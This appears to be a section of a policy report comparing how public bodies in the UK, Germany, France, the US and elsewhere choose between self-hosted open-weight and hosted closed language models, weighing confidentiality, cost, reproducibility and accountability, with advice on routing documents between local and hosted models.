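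| Deployment | Task | Data | Models and machines | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK trade department | Analysis of long documents | Confidential and personal | Open-weight models on machines rented from Amazon | Trial with 15 users, reported in July 2025 |
| KIPITZ, Germany | General text work across ministries | Sensitive, up to the lowest secrecy level | Mainly open-weight models in the government's data centres | In use in July 2026 |
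| Albert and Assistant IA, France | Advice at public-service counters, later general office work | Official, with limits on sensitive data in the Assistant trial | Albert adapted open-weight models; the Assistant is a state-run alternative to services such as ChatGPT | The Assistant trial ended in June 2026 |
| USAi and ChatGPT, United States | Testing models, office work | Mostly unclassified government work | Several vendors' hosted models | In use |
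| Los Alamos, United States | National security research | Classified | A closed OpenAI model on the laboratory's supercomputer | Installed in 2025, with no published comparison |

### Open-weight models at the UK trade department

In March 2025 the Department for Business and Trade announced in *Using generative AI to help users resolve trade barriers* that it was building its own infrastructure for language models, so that staff could use AI on sensitive data. Four months later, Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the department, described the result in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*. Lambert worried that public AI tools might expose trade negotiations or businesses' personal data.

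Staff wanted to find topics in the articles of free trade agreements, analyse consultation responses, extract data from long documents and measure sentiment in parliamentary debates. Some teams had already tried open models on ordinary processors, but larger models such as Llama and Mistral need graphics processors. The department therefore ran its models through SageMaker, an Amazon service, inside a private network with no connection to the public internet.

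"Self-hosted" here means that the department chose the models and controlled access to them, while Amazon owned the machines. The department had more control than a commercial host usually gives, but less than it would have had in its own data centre. This arrangement keeps the text away from the models' developers, but would not necessarily protect it from an American court order addressed to Amazon.

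Lambert reports no critical issues and positive feedback from the 15 users, but gives no error rate for consultations or treaties and no comparison with a closed model. The trial shows that a department can set up such a service, but a ministry with 100,000 responses about buses would still have to test the accuracy of the labels. Lambert calls cost one of the biggest challenges. The department shares machines between teams and has tried running larger models on smaller machines to save money.

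According to *DBT*, the public record of its trial of an assistant called Redbox, the Department for Business and Trade installed the government's existing Redbox code on its own infrastructure. It did not reject other arrangements and was also planning a separate study of Microsoft's Copilot. Consult addressed the same concern about confidentiality by using a closed model in a private Azure account. Confidentiality alone cannot have decided the choice, because two parts of one government chose different kinds of model for the same kind of text.

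### Germany's KIPITZ platform

KIPITZ, run by the federal IT centre ITZBund, gives German federal staff access to several language models through one portal. Bundesregierung (2026), a written government answer to members of parliament, describes KIPITZ as the central platform for sensitive official data. Staff may use it for documents at the lowest of Germany's four secrecy levels, and it sends no data to outside AI providers.

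heise online's *Invisible Revolution* reports that ITZBund built KIPITZ as closed-source software to run open models. The entry *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025) in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies adds that the platform includes open-source components. An outside researcher could therefore download one of its models, but could not reproduce the whole serving environment without ITZBund's help.

The platform spares each ministry from buying servers that would stand idle and soon become outdated, but the savings depend on heavy use. Heise gives a 2026 budget of €1.7 million for KIPITZ and an estimated hardware cost of €40 million, or €10 million a year if the hardware lasted four years. At the example prices used earlier to calculate the break-even volume, ministries would need to process almost 2.9 trillion tokens a year to recover the hardware cost alone. That is around 130,000 tokens per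 working day for each of 100,000 users. A user who requested a few summaries a day would use far fewer, though the government may reasonably pay extra for confidentiality.

KIPITZ can also connect to models on outside servers, according to *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The government's 2026 answer implies that it has not used this option. iGuRu's *Germany's own cloud for its own AI* reports that KIPITZ will be among the first applications on a new government platform, with infrastructure from the German company Schwarz Digits. If the models moved there too, ministries would depend on a contract with a private, though German, host.

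According to the government's answer, ministries set different rules for how staff use AI. The economy ministry requires a two-hour course with five tests before anyone may use KIPITZ. The housing ministry's rules cover only KIPITZ, while the finance ministry also allows limited use of public AI services. The answer contains no figures on the quality of KIPITZ's work.

### What German project teams wanted from a model

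In February 2025, Wachsmann and colleagues asked 85 federal AI projects how they had chosen their models, and analysed 33 that used or planned to use language models. Seventeen ran the model locally. Llama was the most common choice, with 11 projects, followed by Mistral with seven, OpenAI's models with five and DeepSeek with three.

Each team distributed 100 points among its selection criteria. On average, performance received about 20 points and cost received about 12. Influence over suppliers and the ability to switch models, both official goals of German digital policy, received fewer. Six projects gave geopolitics more than ten points. Transparency appeared only in two answers under "other".

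This is weaker evidence that accountability did not matter than it appears, because the questionnaire's list of criteria included licences, experience and internal rules but had no separate entry for confidentiality, accountability or reproducibility. A team could easily have decided on confidentiality grounds that its files must stay inside the government, and then chosen the best model that would run there. The team would then have reported performance as its main criterion, even though confidentiality had already ruled out every hosted model.

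The teams also assessed themselves. A team that cares most about performance may still judge it from press coverage, a habit Dalerci and colleagues noticed among German authorities.

### France's Albert and Assistant IA

France's state digital directorate, DINUM, built Albert by adapting open-weight models, including Meta's Llama. In 2024 the government presented it as a tool to help staff answer residents' questions at France Services, a network of public-service counters. Albert's appeal was that it was a French state tool and did not depend on an American chatbot company.

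By the end of 2025, the emphasis had changed from counter advice to general office work. DINUM gave public servants 10,000 licences for a chat tool called Assistant IA between December 2025 and June 2026. Two official reviews from 2026, one of AI across the administration and one of Assistant IA, do not mention Albert, so they neither explain the change nor assess how well Albert worked at the counters.

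The government's public-transformation directorate (DITP) surveyed testers of the Assistant in the economic, finance and justice ministries for its evaluation, *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). Of those surveyed, 75% considered the Assistant useful for their job and 65% would recommend it, but 57% thought that other AI tools met their needs better. One tester described ChatGPT's answers as more complete and better structured.

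The Assistant still reduced the use of outside tools, with 56% of testers reporting that they used services such as ChatGPT less often at work. A state-run tool can therefore improve confidentiality even if it is not the best available, but the benefit is smaller if many staff keep using the alternatives. Some testers also complained that they could not enter sensitive data in the Assistant, although it was intended to be safer than ChatGPT.

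DITP also timed about 30 volunteers on two tasks. On average, the Assistant saved them 5.4 of the 33 minutes they otherwise needed to summarise a six-page document, and 2.5 of the 21 minutes they needed to answer a chain of emails. Two independent markers scored the AI-assisted summaries 1.28 points higher out of 20 and the emails 0.95 points higher. DITP warns against generalising from such a small group of volunteers. The experiment compared the Assistant with no AI, so it cannot show how a hosted frontier model would have compared.

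Duplication was the wider problem in France. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by three French inspectorates, counted more than 140 AI products in central government. The number of projects per ministry ranged from none to 74, and several departments had built their own general assistants to summarise and translate. Between 2023 and 2025, the interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) committed €8.7 million to AI, while ministries committed €26.2 million. The inspectors want a secure assistant for every public official and shared processors to run it.

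### Hosted models in the US government

American agencies have relied much more on buying access. USAi, the government's shared platform, is only a sandbox for testing models, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. An agency that wants a permanent service may therefore still have to sign its own contract.

Low prices helped those services spread. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 each for a year under a government-wide deal. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to all its staff in December 2025, then switched it off in February 2026 after the president's order. The Commerce Department used Claude for reports and charts, Idaho National Laboratory for programming, and the border agency for summarising documents.

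A price of $1 is a poor guide to what the tool will cost later. If the price rose to $15 per user per month, the normal rate for OpenAI's government licence, a department with 50,000 staff would go from paying $1 to $9 million a year. By then staff would have written prompts and trained colleagues on one vendor's product, leaving the department in a weak position to negotiate.

The other main condition is security approval. Kelley reported that ChatGPT Enterprise, which supplies GPT-5.6 to agencies, has FedRAMP authorisation. This authorisation does not establish that GPT-5.6 can sort disability claims fairly, and an agency that treats it as proof of general quality has skipped the most relevant test, which is how the model performs on the agency's own task.

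Anthropic's removal from USAi gave agencies a practical reason to value having several vendors on the platform. Their public statements do not show that it pushed them towards local open-weight models.

### OpenAI's closed weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, obtained local control of a closed model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Scientists from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

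The laboratories could not use an ordinary hosted service for this work because it was secret, and they wanted a model close to the frontier. The open-weight alternatives were poor at the time. DeepSeek had released R1 ten days before the announcement, but an American weapons laboratory was very unlikely to adopt a Chinese model for its main work. OpenAI did not release its own open-weight model, GPT-OSS, until August.

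The arrangement has several of the advantages usually attributed to open weights. OpenAI cannot suddenly change a copy on an isolated machine, and the laboratory can keep one version running for as long as the agreement allows, so it can repeat an experiment under nearly fixed conditions. Outside scientists cannot repeat the experiment, because the weights and much of the work are secret.

Few other institutions could copy this arrangement. Los Alamos already had a supercomputer, guards and staff with security clearances, which reassured OpenAI that its valuable weights would be protected from theft. A town council could not expect OpenAI to install its best model on the council's own machines. The contract's terms on inspecting or adapting the weights are not public, so it is clearer that Los Alamos controls the machine than that it controls the model.

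### What procurement rules require

The White House budget office issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025 that govern most federal purchases of AI. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and M-25-22 covers its acquisition. Neither applies to national security systems, so they did not govern the choice of model at Los Alamos.

Memorandum M-25-22 directs agencies to use contracts to limit their dependence on suppliers. Agencies should seek terms that let them move their data and models elsewhere, pass knowledge to a new supplier and understand the price. Vendors may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies should also test what they buy and keep checking its performance.

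M-25-21 adds stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. The benefits office's triage would probably qualify, but a tool that drafts internal emails would not.

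Neither memorandum requires agencies to prefer open-weight models. M-25-21 encourages agencies to share code they commission and to publish it where they can, but an agency can publish its own code and still use a closed model. The budget office's later memorandum on unbiased AI does not require a preference either, and it advises against forcing vendors to disclose weights. American policy therefore seeks portability and testing through contracts and lets agencies choose between closed and open-weight models.

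The French inspectors, Cunéo and colleagues, propose standard clauses on documentation, auditability, traceability and reversibility (the ability to leave a supplier and take the work elsewhere). They present these clauses as a way to limit technological dependence, though they also discuss transparency and human oversight. A buyer who follows their reasoning may ask for an audit right mainly to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, but that right would still be useful to a claimant.

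Dutch advice gives openness more weight. TNO advises government buyers to compare models on openness, European character, technical specifications and intended use. The framework doesn't require them to pick an open model, and they still have to decide how much performance to give up for one that is more open or more European.

### Which reasons decided each case

Public bodies usually list several benefits in official statements about their choice of model, so the best evidence of the deciding reason is a restriction that ruled out some options. The table gives a judgement of the deciding reason on that basis.

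| Deployment | What seems to have decided it | What officials or observers also mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| UK trade department | Confidentiality | Shared costs, responsible use |
| KIPITZ | Confidentiality and independence from foreign suppliers | Shared costs, choice of models, transparency |
| Albert and Assistant IA | Independence and confidentiality | Productivity, staff satisfaction |
| USAi and hosted services | Quick access, price and security approval | Choice of vendors |
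| Los Alamos | Secrecy and capability | Scientific progress |

Wachsmann and colleagues compared the national strategies of 22 countries and classed two, Austria and Italy, as conservative. Both countries worry that opaque models from outside companies could harm fair procedure and democratic accountability. According to the study, such worries often lead governments to limit APIs or demand open-source software, even where a strategy does not name digital sovereignty as a goal.

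APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), a press release on Austria's government assistant GovGPT, describes the tool as secure and sovereign and promises less routine work. Accountability may have influenced the underlying strategy, but the release does not give it as a reason for the tool. The chancellery began using GovGPT on 20 July 2026, and other ministries are to follow. The federal computing centre processes the data, and Digital Austria describes a shared service there that uses European language models.

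None of the deployments described here provides comparable evidence for reproducibility. The Swiss developers of Apertus made openness a central aim, but they were building a model rather than choosing one for an agency.

The tasks these systems perform help to explain why accountability did not figure in the choices. *Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) compares seven German public-sector systems, including KIPITZ, and describes their functions as free-form assistance that is not yet part of formal procedures. No court will ask for a model's weights because an official discarded a bad draft. These choices are therefore weak evidence about how much accountability should matter when agencies use a model to sort claims.

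Hosting a model locally does not by itself create a record of how it is used. In June 2026 the newspaper Die Zeit reported that AI had written at least one entire speech by Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Members of parliament asked which model he had used, with what prompts, and what the ministry had filed. The federal government replied that prompts are usually interim results of internal work, and that it had no further information. Using an open-weight model on a government server would not by itself have improved this answer.

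### Local projects that stalled or disappointed

Governments announce launches more readily than closures, so failed local deployments are hard to count. Most of the evidence comes from complaints, replacements and plans that governments stopped mentioning.

In Hesse, staff praised the interface and training for AIGude, the German state's own assistant, but wanted better answers and more information sources. According to a government answer published by the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament, the developers responded by changing the language model and connecting more sources. The tax and finance administration also bought 400 licences from Mistral. Changing the model while keeping the assistant illustrates a benefit of modular software. The extra licences suggest that AIGude did not cover everyone's needs, though they do not prove that it had failed.

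Legal problems can stop a project before anyone learns whether the model works. German teams told Wachsmann and colleagues that unclear rules and a lack of legal expertise delayed projects and could even end them. The teams rated their legal knowledge at about 5 out of 10, compared with 8 for knowledge of their subject. Poor data also caused problems. Some teams had scans, videos and technical drawings in many formats, and a better model would not have organized those files.

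Tiemann and Wachsmann consider a single German platform for everyone unrealistic because the existing projects are well advanced and serve different users. They recommend interchangeable components, so that a translation tool built in Munich could run in Hamburg. The French inspectors worry about a "graveyard of proofs-of-concept" and want staff to help design tools around the work they do.

An agency also has a problem if its official tool is so weak or restricted that staff turn to others. Cunéo and colleagues estimate from a survey of local government that unauthorised AI use could affect up to 40% of French public officials. Even if an agency bans hosted services, staff may paste letters into chatbots on their own phones.

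### Sending tasks to different models

Many public bodies have chosen a mixture. Germany's finance ministry gives staff KIPITZ for internal work and lets them use public AI services only with public data and without logging in. A press officer can use an outside chatbot to translate a published speech, but must use KIPITZ for an unpublished budget paper.

Lu and colleagues recommend much the same division, with commercial models for less sensitive tasks and more control where the risks are greater. They also describe how SkillsFuture Singapore, a government training agency, combines the two approaches in one task. The agency keeps its case files in a private database and uses a purchased model to analyse 30,000 cases each quarter. Both run in a controlled environment, so the agency does not send its files to a public chatbot. Lu and colleagues report that the work became 62.5 times faster,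 but this figure does not measure how many cases the model got wrong.

Using several models is easier if they accept requests in the same form. The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt offers its departments a range of open models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. DCC-BS's *Hosted Models & AI APIs* explains that the canton chooses models based on its hardware, the use case and how much text they need to handle. A department could move an application from OpenAI to a local model without rewriting all its software, but it would have to test its prompts again.

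A system that mixes local and hosted models needs a rule for where each document goes, applied before any outside model sees the text. The simplest rule sorts documents by origin. For example, ordinary software can send everything from the benefits database to the local model and let staff choose a hosted model for published reports. Asking a hosted model to decide whether a letter is confidential would defeat the purpose, because the letter would first have to be sent outside the institution.

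Sending only difficult cases to a stronger model is more attractive. In the example of the department that sorts 100,000 documents, the local model makes 6,000 errors and a hosted one makes 4,000. Of the local model's errors, 4,500 are in the 15,000 documents it is least confident about. If the department sends those documents to the hosted model, which gets 3,000 of them wrong, the total falls to 4,500 errors, including the 1,500 in documents handled locally. The department gets three-quarters of the reduction in errors it would get from sending out every document, but sends out only 15% of them.

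Those 15,000 documents may not be a random sample. If the local model is less reliable on letters from people who write German or English as a second language, their letters will leave the building more often than other people's. These people would get more accurate sorting but less privacy. Before adopting the system, the department should measure whose documents would be sent out and check whether a human reviewer could handle those documents instead.

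Public bodies also need a rule for when the local server goes down, because software designed to keep the service running might automatically send everything to the hosted model. For confidential files, the safe response is to stop and queue the work. The log should record which model handled each document so that an auditor can tell whether a strange result came from the model or from the switch between models.

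### Research, routine drafting and decisions about individuals

The same agency can sensibly use three different arrangements, because mistakes and interruptions have different consequences in each kind of work.

| Consideration | Published research | Routine drafting | Decisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to check the output | Other researchers | The official who sends the text | An officer, the person affected and perhaps a court |
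| Need for a later rerun | High | Usually low | High until appeals end |
| Confidentiality | Depends on the source material | Depends on the document | Nearly always high |
| Effect of an interruption | Delay, and a possible break in the data | Inconvenience | Delayed payments or services |
| Reasonable starting point | Open weights in a fixed environment | The best approved tool for that document | A stored model version, local if practical, with an officer making the decision |

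**Published research.** Staff at the UK trade department wanted to measure sentiment in parliamentary speeches. Suppose a university does this for 50,000 speeches. The speeches are public, so the reason to avoid a hosted model is reproducibility, not confidentiality. If an open-weight model performs about as well as a closed one on speeches that researchers have labelled by hand, the university should use it and keep the whole serving environment. If a closed model is clearly better, the university can use a dated version and also publish results from an open-weight model for comparison. A study of how ChatGPT itself treats politicians has to use ChatGPT.

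**Routine drafting.** A council officer who wants a politer version of a letter about bins needs a good draft and can read all of it before sending it. Being able to reproduce that draft next year has almost no value. A hosted closed model is a reasonable choice unless the text contains personal details, in which case an approved government cloud or shared local platform is reasonable. Quality matters partly because staff can use other tools instead, as the French testers' preferences suggest. The council should still save the final letter and know who approved it. A ministerial speech should have a fuller record because the public may reasonably ask who wrote it.

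A benefits office that uses a model to sort claims needs accurate results for each group of claimants, a private place to process medical records, and a copy of the system that will remain available until the last appeal is decided. An open-weight model on a government server makes the last two easier to provide, if the office has competent staff to run it. If no open-weight model is accurate enough, a closed model can be acceptable under a contract that keeps the version available and lets an auditor test it with altered claims. If the vendor refuses those terms, the office should leave the sorting to officers.

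A single case can combine these arrangements. A local model might help sort a claim before an officer reads the file, decides and writes down the reasons. A hosted model could then rewrite those reasons in plainer language, working from a version without names or medical details. The officer would have to compare the new text with the original, because a fluent letter that changes "your evidence stops in March" to "you have no evidence" could lead the claimant to appeal against the wrong thing.
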